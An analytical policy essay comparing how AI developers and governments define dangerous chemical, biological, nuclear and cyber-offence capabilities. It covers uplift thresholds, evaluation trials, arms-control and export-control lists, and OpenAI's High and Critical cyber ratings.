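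One of those criteria is that a risk must be measurable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes tracked categories as areas where the company has "mature evaluations", and OpenAI believes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI therefore moved the nuclear category because it couldn't test for the risk properly, and the move doesn't imply that the danger is small. The company continues to build safeguards against high-risk requests about nuclear weapons and to test whether its models refuse them.

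Commentators disagreed about the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticized the new list as a whole, writing that "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, said the research categories seemed good. Both reactions are understandable, since putting a risk in a research category lowers its status if OpenAI used to track it but raises it if OpenAI used to leave it out.

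OpenAI's reasons are stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. Building a nuclear bomb requires overcoming obstacles such as classified designs, fissile material and ballistics, none of which apply to a radiological weapon. For radiological risks, OpenAI says only that its nuclear work informs its work on them and that nuclear risks are probably much more severe. Perhaps a radiological attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. In that case, the two risks share a category for different reasons, nuclear because it is too hard to measure and radiological because it may be too small. Even for nuclear weapons, the research category includes help with "access to" a nuclear threat, which could mean theft or smuggling, and keeping designs secret doesn't prevent either.

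OpenAI returns to the heading "CBRN" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for California and the EU, but the three tiers under that heading still concentrate on biology and chemistry. Tier 2 requires help with "known biological or chemical threats", and tier 3 repeats the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework, with a biological agent as its example of a novel threat. OpenAI explains that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, tests biology first because the harm could be greater, and is still developing threat models for radiological and nuclear threats. Under these tiers, no amount of help with a known nuclear or radiological weapon would move a model from tier 1 to tier 2. Tier 3 is less clear, because "highly dangerous novel threat vector" could cover a new radiological weapon now that the phrase appears under a broader heading.

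Anthropic has narrowed its label over time. Its 2025 thresholds were "CBRN-3" and "CBRN-4". When it released Claude Opus 4, it turned on protections to stop the model from helping with any of the four kinds of weapon, but it initially focused its tests on biological weapons because of their possible consequences. Its June 2026 legislative proposal listed "biological weapons" as the first of four risk categories (Anthropic, 2026). A risk report it published in August had a chapter on "CB weapons", meaning chemical and biological weapons.

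The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for the other two kinds. Anthropic's documents about individual models refer to them as CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
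- CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, all the way from design to deployment.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic rewrote it in May 2026 and called the change a clarification, but the rewrite may have changed which models meet the threshold. A model that made such a team twice as fast without replacing its specialist could plausibly have met the old wording but would not meet the new one.

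Meta's thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted them in May 2025, also pair chemistry with biology. They describe small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors who become able to complete "complex chemical and biological workflows". Amazon and Microsoft used the full CBRN group at the time.

### One verdict or four?

The best argument for a broad category is that it doesn't exclude a risk just because it is hard to test. A company that lists only biology and chemistry has no threshold for a model that turns out to be good at helping smugglers obtain radioactive material. The broad category also matches California's legal definition, which covers all four kinds of weapon. A company that splits them in its voluntary policy therefore has to recombine them in its legal one, as OpenAI has done.

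Some of the hazards also overlap. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, so they are biological in origin and chemical in effect, which is a reason to keep at least the biological and chemical categories together. Some governance problems are also similar enough for specialists to discuss them jointly. More than 100 experts met in California in April 2026 to consider how AI may affect both nuclear and biological weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*.

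The argument for splitting CBRN is that one verdict can't describe four different hazards. If a company announces that its model has crossed a "CBRN threshold", some readers will imagine a terrorist with a nuclear bomb, although the company may have tested only biology. A reassuring verdict is worse, because "below the CBRN threshold" could mean that the model stayed below the threshold in biology tests and nobody examined the chemical, radiological or nuclear hazards. Splitting also lets a company assign each hazard to specialists, including people with security clearance for nuclear questions.

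OpenAI's pairing of biological and chemical hazards doesn't entirely solve this problem. OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could get too low a rating.

The broad CBRN category works well for safeguards, because filters can refuse requests about all four kinds of weapon without anyone measuring how much the model would have helped. Test results, however, are more informative if a company reports each hazard separately and says which ones it didn't test.

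### What the industry agrees "uplift" means

A company also has to decide what counts as dangerous help, however it groups the hazards. The Frontier Model Forum found that its six members' thresholds were variations on one idea, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses the shared threshold if it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help than other resources do in getting, making or using a biological weapon.

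The Forum calls this a "biosafety" threshold, though specialists usually use that word for preventing accidents and "biosecurity" for preventing deliberate misuse. The Forum also draws its consensus on biology from company rules that were broader. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft had written theirs about CBRN weapons, and OpenAI and Meta had included chemistry.

The brief leaves other matters open besides the baseline and the meaning of "significant". The six companies fully agreed only that it is important to measure help for low-skilled people, although several also had thresholds for experts. Only some asked whether a novice could carry out the work reliably. Reliability matters because an attacker who succeeds once in fifty tries needs far more time and materials than one who succeeds half the time.

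The Forum recommends using the threshold to decide whether to investigate further or add safeguards, and basing that decision on several kinds of evidence. It doesn't treat crossing the threshold as proof that an attack is likely. Strong signs include a model performing much better than other resources at generating or judging ideas for a threat, helping acquire materials, solving problems with design and production, helping with release, or doing biological research by itself.

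### Four choices behind every uplift claim

As with "cyber uplift", it matters who gets the help and what the comparison is. For weapons, it also matters whether the threat is already known and how much of the path to an attack the test covers. The current thresholds, and Meta's from May 2025, differ from one another on these points.

| Threshold | Who gets help? | Known or novel threat? | How much of the path? | Compared with what? |
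|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (tier 2) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known | Creating the threat | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (tier 3), first route | An expert | Novel | Developing the threat | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical (tier 3), second route | Nobody; the model works alone with equipment | Novel or regulated | The full engineering or synthesis cycle | Not stated |
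| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, a science degree | Known | Creating or obtaining, and deploying | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel | From design to deployment | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, critical level | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Either | Whatever the reference scenarios include | No generative AI |
| Meta, May 2025 | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Not stated | Complex laboratory workflows | Other public research and tools |

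"Novice" rarely means a complete beginner. A chemistry graduate counts as a person with a basic background under CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, but Microsoft's 2025 framework gave "STEM education" as its example of *medium* skill. If a model helped that graduate make a known weapon, Anthropic would say it had crossed CB-1, while Microsoft would have rated it "High" and reserved "Critical" for a model that did the same for someone less skilled. Google classifies people by their resources instead, so it might rank a rich amateur above a poor professor. The second route to OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do alone, so it isn't really uplift.

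**Known or novel.** A known threat is one that someone has already shown to work, and the attacker has to reproduce it. A novel threat requires original research, so CB-2 and the first route to OpenAI's Critical level focus on experts. The distinction now affects what developers look for. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to help novices with known weapons, so its assessment of that model focused on whether it could replace or accelerate experts. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with outsiders and to run more tests with human participants.

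A model may be excellent at one stage of an attack and useless at the next. Help with a single stage matters if that stage was what stopped attackers, but otherwise they still fail later on. CB-2 therefore requires a model to help with the entire path, which makes the threshold very hard to test.

OpenAI chose the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT, as its baseline, and almost any capable model looks helpful compared with those. Anthropic's older CBRN-3 threshold also fixed the attacker's resources, allowing funding and up to a year. Even small differences in tools can distort a comparison. Infobae reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the testing organisation, SecureBio, had let Astra search the web but not the models it was compared with.

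### One model, opposite verdicts

Suppose testers study one model using harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and a company calls uplift significant if the success rate at least doubles. The numbers here are invented.

| Who? | Threat | Part of the path | Baseline | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Known | One step | 2021 tools | 20% | 44% | 2.2 | Yes |
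| Novices | Known | One step | Today's tools | 40% | 44% | 1.1 | No |
| Experts | Known | One step | 2021 tools | 80% | 88% | 1.1 | No |
| Novices | Novel | One step | 2021 tools | 1% | 1% | 1.0 | No |
| Novices | Known | Whole path | 2021 tools | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | No |
| Experts | Novel | Whole path | Today's tools | 4% | 10% | 2.5 | Yes |

The model gives significant uplift when novices attempt one step of a known threat and the comparison is with 2021. The answer becomes "no" if any one of these four conditions changes, but "yes" again if all four do. The second "yes" is more frightening because the model is then helping experts create something new.

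Whether a result counts also depends on the company's rule. If the rule required a gain of ten percentage points instead of a doubling, the experts' gain of six points would no longer count.

Developers often have no figures of this kind, because comparing people with and without a model is slow and expensive, so they use the model's own test scores instead. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released in October 2026, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and scored 78.3%, while Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, according to Infobae. Because the weights are the same, the difference in scores comes from the refusals. To estimate the ability that refusals hide, OpenAI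 also counted every refusal as a correct answer. That raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

By this method, the model passed the mark in three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High for biology and chemistry. That rating may well be right, but the knowledge test didn't involve novices, with or without the model. The test shows only that the model has knowledge that could produce uplift.

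### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

In a randomised trial from February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 people with little relevant experience attempt a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

In the group with AI, 5.2% of people completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. By this measure, AI gave novices no uplift over the internet at the time during a long stretch of practical work. But so few people in either group succeeded that two or three more finishing in the AI group could have reversed the result.

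Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect of AI on a typical single task. People with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at that one step, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data (a post hoc analysis), so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned one.

The two figures don't contradict each other, but it would be easy to misuse the second. Suppose an attack took three independent steps and a model improved the odds of each by the same factor $r$. The chance of completing all three would rise by

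$$r^3$$

With $r = 1.4$, this is about 2.7, but at the ends of the interval it is 0.4 and 18. The same data would therefore fit a model that cuts a novice's chances by more than half or one that multiplies them by 18. Real steps also aren't independent, because someone who is clumsy at the first is probably clumsy at the second.

Neither figure matches a developer's threshold exactly. OpenAI defines uplift relative to the tools of 2021, but the participants without AI had the internet of 2025, which probably offers more, so the trial may understate uplift by that definition. The trial also covered laboratory work but not acquiring materials or using a weapon, both of which CB-1 includes. It used models from mid-2025, which are well behind GPT-6 Astra.

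The result is still compatible with the precautions Anthropic took when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said only that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model helped novices make weapons. The result doesn't rule this out either, because its interval extends to 2.62.

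## Can arms-control and export-control lists mark the boundary of a category?

Developers mostly don't define the words their CBRN thresholds depend on, such as "weapon", "threat" and "known". Governments have spent decades defining these words, often by treaty, and keep lists of dangerous chemicals, organisms and equipment. An AI developer could adopt those lists and call a model dangerous if it helps someone make anything on them. Developers who used the same list would at least be testing for the same things, and critics couldn't accuse them of inventing a boundary to suit their own products.

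### Items, purposes and functions

An official definition can name the items it covers, or it can depend on purpose (what someone wants a thing for) or function (what the thing can do).

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Under the definition published by the OPCW, the treaty's inspection body, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A plastics factory may therefore keep tonnes of a toxic chemical, but a single drum of it is a chemical weapon if a militia keeps it to poison its enemies, even if the militia has no shell or sprayer to deliver it.

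The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the Parliament of Canada's copy of the annex. They mainly identify what inspectors should monitor. The treaty's trade controls also apply to scheduled chemicals, as the WTO explains. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), notes that inspections extend to some factories that make unscheduled chemicals.

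The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no list. It covers biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with equipment designed to use them in hostilities. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, argue that this makes the treaty future-proof, because a pathogen designed by AI is still a biological agent.

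They also identify two drawbacks. Intent is hard to prove, and the treaty has no system for verifying it because negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001. States can also disagree about what counts as an agent. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands said the treaty didn't cover insects.

Export controls rely much more on lists. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments, has met since 1985 to agree on which chemicals, organisms, toxins and equipment need an export licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has one list of items designed for nuclear use and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Within the US, laboratories must generally register with the government to hold organisms and toxins on the select agents list.

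| Instrument | What puts something inside the line? | What do the rules restrict? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose; the schedules guide inspections and trade controls | Making, holding, transferring and using weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Purpose, with no list | Making, holding and transferring weapons, and helping others to get them |
| Australia Group | A place on a list | Exports |
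| US select agents list | A place on the list | Possession, use and transfer |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | A place on one of two lists | Exports |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and dual-use goods | A place on a list, although the entry on intrusion software depends on function | Exports |

### "Known", "regulated" and "novel"

AI developers already borrow from these instruments, but rarely. Of the six companies whose biological thresholds the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, only OpenAI referred to an official list. The Forum itself advises testing whether a model can help with "known or novel" threats, but doesn't name a list that would separate the two.

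Usage policies, the rules that users must accept, can borrow more directly from the law. Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models barred uses subject to US arms-export regulations or to the US laws that implement the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Meta therefore didn't have to write its own definition of a weapon.

The top tier of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses existing lists for two purposes. A model working alone reaches that tier if it can make a "regulated or novel biological threat", where "regulated" helps define which threats count. A model that assists an expert reaches it if the threat is, for example, "comparable to a novel CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC, the main US public health agency, uses the term "Category A", not "Class A", for the agents it gives highest priority in bioterrorism planning. A novel agent cannot already be on the CDC's list, so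 OpenAI must be using the list to indicate how severe the harm would be.

The second use is easier to defend. In the first, OpenAI doesn't specify who must have regulated the threat. The US select agents list includes diseases that harm only crops or livestock, so on a literal reading a model could reach the top tier by making a wheat disease that has never infected a person. Other threats could be missed by the wording. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators left the virus that caused it off the select agents list, which was sensible because registering laboratories does little about a virus that is already everywhere. The virus is also no longer novel, so if "regulated" refers only to that list, a model that could make it unaided wouldn't meet this part of the definition. It might still meet another part, and OpenAI would surely be alarmed. The lower tier uses the broader word "known",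 which would cover the virus.

### What the lists leave out

Novel agents are not on any control list, but the highest thresholds at both Anthropic and OpenAI concern novel threats. A developer that relied only on these lists would test most carefully for weapons that governments already understand.

The 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, shows how the general purpose criterion helps. The attackers used a nerve agent from a family that was not on the convention's schedules, but their purpose made it a chemical weapon, so nobody had to amend the treaty before condemning the attack. Governments agreed to add such agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first amendment to the schedules since the convention came into force.

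Two years is slow compared with AI development, but even an up-to-date list may suit a different purpose. According to NACWC, the schedules reflect toxicity, past use in war and commercial utility. Commercial utility matters because inspectors can't treat a chemical that is widely used in industry like one with almost no peaceful use. A chemical's place in the schedules therefore partly reflects how inconvenient it would be to control. NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals* lists a chemical's importance in producing other chemicals of concern among the criteria for Schedule 3, so some entries matter mainly as ingredients. An AI developer that ranked threats by schedule would be ranking them partly by how much controls would burden industry, as well as by their danger to victims.

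Nuclear lists fit even less well, because they concentrate on materials and equipment.

### Shipments and answers

Most of the lists govern things that people can hold or ship, whereas a model supplies knowledge and help. Suppose a man already has legal laboratory equipment and asks a chatbot why his attempt to grow a dangerous organism keeps failing. The chatbot's answer may be the most important help he gets, but it doesn't involve transferring any listed item.

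Export-control lists do cover some knowledge, because they include "technology", meaning information needed to develop or produce a listed item. However, US export rules generally exempt published information, and most of the information a model can provide comes from published text. If the chatbot combined advice from six public papers, an export lawyer might find nothing to control, even though the man could never have found or understood the papers himself. The lawyer might reach a different conclusion if the chatbot worked out a production method that nobody had published.

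The treaties are better on this point. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, as NTI summarises it, governments promise not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" anyone to acquire a biological weapon. That could easily cover advice. But the promise binds companies only through national law, and it doesn't specify how much help counts as assistance.

A list can settle what a test should be about, but the developer still has to decide who gets the help, how much help is too much, and what to compare it with. This is a limitation, though perhaps not a reason to reject lists. Two companies that both tested for help with agents on the select agents list might still define a novice differently, but they would agree on which agents to cover.

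### A minimum, with a test above it

The obvious solution is to use a list as a minimum, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A threshold could cover help with any agent on a named list that can seriously harm people, and with any other agent that could do comparable harm. A developer then couldn't argue that a listed agent was too obscure to test for, or ignore a new one because no official had listed it yet. OpenAI's comparison with the CDC's top category already covers unlisted agents in roughly this way.

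Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the genetic sequences of listed organisms and check who the customer is. US government guidance for these companies from 2010 relied mainly on the select agents list. A 2023 revision also recommended looking for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, whether or not they come from a listed organism. This tests for function, so it can flag a dangerous gene that screening against a list of organisms would miss. But it needs more judgement, because biologists don't know what every gene does, and a company that flags too many harmless orders will delay a lot of medical research.

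The treaties' test of purpose is harder to apply to a model. When a company tests a model before release, the model has no particular user whose purpose evaluators could examine. A test of function works better because evaluators can ask what the model enables people to make and how much harm it could do.

Purpose becomes a useful criterion once people start using the model. Under the treaties, inspectors can treat the type and quantity of a substance as evidence of what its owner wants it for. Bijl and colleagues' proposal for inspecting biological facilities goes further, scoring each one from 1 to 4 on technical risk, oversight by its leaders, negligence and transparency, and treating missing safeguards as a sign of possible intent. An AI company could similarly consider whether a user belongs to a recognised laboratory or keeps asking how to avoid detection. OpenAI already offers GPT-Rosalind-6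 only to approved organisations, which is a crude way of checking purpose in advance.

Bijl and colleagues suggest that inspectors could average the four scores, but an average can hide a high technical risk. A facility with the worst score for technical risk and the best score for the other three would average 1.75, which is close to their second tier, for research that is probably peaceful. A well-organised weapons programme with excellent paperwork might therefore be rated as probably peaceful.

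### Should anyone publish a list for AI?

The official lists are already public, so a company that refers to them reveals nothing new. A list written specially for AI could be more dangerous, because the details needed to improve on the official lists would be very useful to an attacker. It would have to name the unlisted agents that experts fear most, the stages where novices usually fail, and the kinds of advice that would get them past those stages.

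One reply is to publish the rule and restrict the details. The public could know that a company tests whether its models help with agents that could cause harm comparable to that of a listed agent, while only vetted specialists had access to the examples. This follows the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers, under which full threat models go only to trusted networks. But companies with identical public rules could keep very different private lists without anyone outside knowing. A government body could reduce this problem by keeping one restricted list for all developers.

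### What happened with intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement shows what can go wrong when governments define a dual-use item by its function. Its members, 42 states in 2025, agree by consensus on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods, and each state applies the lists through its own law. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) says that the members added two kinds of surveillance technology in 2013, after the Arab Spring exposed human rights abuses involving Western spyware.

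One addition covered a narrow set of systems for monitoring internet traffic, and few people objected. The other concerned "intrusion software", which members defined by features such as the ability to avoid detection. Derasat's *Why an Arms Control Pact Has Security Experts Up in Arms* explains that the control applied to systems, equipment and components designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software.

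Security professionals do these things as part of their jobs. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network needs software that avoids the bank's defences, because real attackers will use such software. When the US government proposed a rule to implement the control in May 2015, it received a "deluge" of comments from industry and civil society, according to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). Many commenters warned that the rule would discourage legitimate research into software flaws and so damage the national security it was meant to protect.

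*United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* (Hall, 2016) reports that the US gave way, with the commerce secretary saying in a letter dated 1 March 2016 that the government would not impose the controls. The US went back to the other members, and in 2016 and 2017 they agreed to exempt the disclosure of software flaws and the response to cyber incidents. The EU had applied the original controls fairly quickly, but the US did not adopt the amended ones until 2021.

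The exemptions matter most for anyone who wants to define a category of AI capability. The original definition was based on what software does, but attackers and defenders use software that does the same things. Members fixed this by exempting activities according to their purpose, which left them with a mixture of tests, as the chemical treaty's drafters had. OpenAI's middle tier for cyber offence has a similar difficulty, because attackers and defenders could both use a model that automatically finds and exploits software flaws. A broad definition causes fewer problems in a safety framework, however, if crossing the threshold leads only to more assessment. The earlier objections would apply again if crossing it meant refusing every security researcher who asked for help.

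Korzak also shows that a shared definition doesn't guarantee a shared policy. The US and the EU started with the same text in 2013 but treated it differently for eight years. Israel, which has a large spyware industry, isn't a member of the arrangement, and its own controls on intrusion software are weaker than those from 2013. The arrangement also restricts only transfers. In 2021, investigations by journalists indicated that several EU governments had used the Israeli spyware Pegasus without triggering export controls.

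### The short life of the model-weights rule

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security tried a simpler definition, this time of AI models themselves. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. The Bureau chose weights because they are expensive to reproduce, while a model's basic design is often public or easy to reconstruct.

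The control covered models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. According to the National Law Review, exporters needed a licence for every destination, and approval was likely for a group of favoured countries and refusal likely elsewhere. Published weights were exempt. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* adds that the threshold rose with the most advanced published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an unpublished one trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer need a licence.

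Most of this definition was easier to apply than "significant uplift", because it required only knowing how much computing had gone into a model. But the amount of computing is only loosely related to the danger. One of the Bureau's reasons for the rule was that a model trained on chemical or biological data might help non-experts make weapons. Specialised biology models usually need far less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule would have missed many of the models that best fitted this description. The moving threshold also allowed risk creep.

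The rule had almost no practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, as GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Following an executive order, the Bureau refers to AI in the new rule as "Super Intelligence", so the name of the technology has also changed since 2025. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the change removed the entry for model weights. The new controls apply to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

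## Where does dangerous cyber offence begin?

Governments that tried to control intrusion software found that attackers and defenders use the same tools. AI developers have the same difficulty when they decide how much hacking ability is dangerous. A security researcher looking for a flaw in a web browser does the same work as a thief, and either may write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The researcher needs the exploit to prove that the flaw matters. They differ in what they do next. The researcher tells the browser's maker, while the thief uses the exploit or sells it.

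OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber for this kind of work and released it to a small group of vetted customers in November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many of the world's servers run. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI has sent 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers with proposed patches. The patches should make Linux safer, but until server owners install them, the same exploits would work for a criminal.

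The other difficulty is that most attacks aren't catastrophic. The usual victim loses some money or a few days' work. Even NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate. That is far below the "hundreds of billions" threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A category that included every attack would therefore be mostly ordinary crime. Limiting it to catastrophes would leave almost no past cases to learn from.

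### Five dividing lines

The definitions now in use separate dangerous cyber offence from the rest by some mixture of five things:

- how much skill or scale the model adds to a human attacker
- how much of the operation the model carries out alone
- whether the flaws or methods are new
- how well defended the target is
- whether the target is critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

OpenAI has two sets of levels for cyber offence, which largely coincide. Tier 2 in its Frontier Governance Framework repeats most of the "High" level from the Preparedness Framework, and tier 3 repeats "Critical".

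| Definition | Skill or scale added | Autonomy | Novelty | Target's defences | Critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Lower barriers to entry or greater impact | Automation is only an example | Not required | Not stated | Included, but not required |
| OpenAI, tier 1 | As much as public resources give, or material technical help | Not required | Known methods | Not stated | Not stated |
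| OpenAI, tier 2 and "High" | Removes obstacles to working at scale | Automates whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Not required | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | Not stated |
| OpenAI, tier 3 and "Critical" | No human skill needed | Complete, or complete once someone sets a goal | Unknown flaws or new strategies | "Hardened" | "Critical systems", for unknown flaws |
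| Google | "Sufficient uplift" to add severe expected harm | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

OpenAI's lowest tier, Tier 1, includes "material technical assistance to active cyber operations", provided the methods are known. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations, so a model in this tier would be useful to criminals. That placement makes sense only if the higher tiers are for severe harm and the company deals with ordinary crime in other ways.

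Unlike "High", the description of tier 2 also specifies who benefits, "small organizations". Its examples add stealth, consistency and some technical novelty. OpenAI doesn't say whether a model needs all of these to reach the tier, so a model that automated old attacks clumsily and without stealth could arguably be High without reaching tier 2.

Google has a single cyber level and uses only one of the five lines. A model reaches that level if its help with "high impact cyber attacks" would add expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This means Google has to forecast harm instead of settling what "hardened" means. Google has a lower level for significant but not severe harm for CBRN but not for cyber, where most of the harm so far has been of that kind.

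These differences matter for models that are strong on one line and weak on the others. Three invented examples:

| What the model does | EU Code | OpenAI, "High" | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the number of dental practices a gang can rob, using old flaws | Probably not, because the attacks aren't sophisticated | Arguable, because the gang gains scale but its targets are poorly defended | Only if the thefts add up to severe harm and count as "high impact" |
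| Guides an expert, step by step, into a well-defended water company | Probably, if the attack counts as large-scale | Probably not, because the expert still does much of the work | Yes, if the added expected harm is severe |
| Breaks into one reasonably defended company without help | Perhaps not, because one company may not be "large-scale" | Yes, if it can do so reliably | Probably not, unless many people would use it |

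The water company case is the most worrying of the three for OpenAI's definition. ailabwatch raised the same problem in 2025, calling the High threshold vague and pointing out that models might "massively boost humans" before they automated anything. OpenAI's later *Strengthening cyber resilience* also counts a model as High if it can "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". The water company's attacker gets this sort of help. But OpenAI didn't change the wording of the framework, so whether the model in this case counts as High depends on which description one uses.

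### What the security field's own vocabulary can add

Security professionals already have shared names for much of this. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue called ATT&CK. It names attackers' aims during an operation, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines, and the techniques they have used to achieve them. In 2011, the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted the attack chain, or "kill chain", for computer intrusions. Its version divides an attack into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the final objective. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10.

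With these vocabularies, a developer could specify what it had tested. Outsiders learn little from a statement like "The model completed most tasks in our cyber evaluation." A list of the ATT&CK techniques in the evaluation might show that the developer thoroughly tested ways into a network but never whether the model could stay hidden there. Investigators could also describe an AI agent's attack in the same words as a human's, and count how often the two use the same technique. The Frontier Model Forum's six cyber skills partly serve this purpose, but they don't correspond neatly to either ATT&CK or the chain.

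None of these vocabularies measures uplift. ATT&CK has the same entry for a technique whether the attacker is a novice who just learned it from a chatbot or an intelligence officer who has used it for years. It also records techniques that attackers have already used, so it can't include the "novel strategies" in OpenAI's top tier, much as control lists can't include novel pathogens.

Severity scores have a different limitation, because they describe the flaw and not the ability needed to find it. A model that discovers a flaw rated 6 in software that experts had searched for years has shown much more ability than one that repeats a published report of a flaw rated 9.8, which adds almost nothing. Attackers can also combine flaws, and the separate scores don't show what the combination allows.

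The scores' labels can also cause confusion. CVSS rates flaws "high" from 7 and "critical" from 9, and OpenAI uses the same words for levels of capability. CNA's report on GPT-6 Cyber uses "Critical" for the model and "critical" for the 304 Linux findings, and adds that Mozilla rated 81 of the model's Firefox discoveries "high". OpenAI's definition of a Critical model also refers to "critical systems", which is a third meaning. A model rated only High could therefore find a critical flaw in a system that isn't critical, and even an accurate news report of this could confuse most readers.

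### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its next models might pose a High cybersecurity risk. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI attributed much of the danger to models working for longer without help, which makes brute-force attacks more practical.

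As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, the first model to get that rating for cybersecurity. It didn't claim to have proved that the model met the definition. Its Frontier Governance Framework states more generally that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

OpenAI waited for more evidence before rating a model at the next level, Critical. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. It tightened security and paused internal work that fell short of the new requirements, but it didn't rate Astra Critical until 1 September. In February, "cannot rule out" had been enough for OpenAI to treat a model as High, but in August it led only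 to stricter controls. This may be partly because the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

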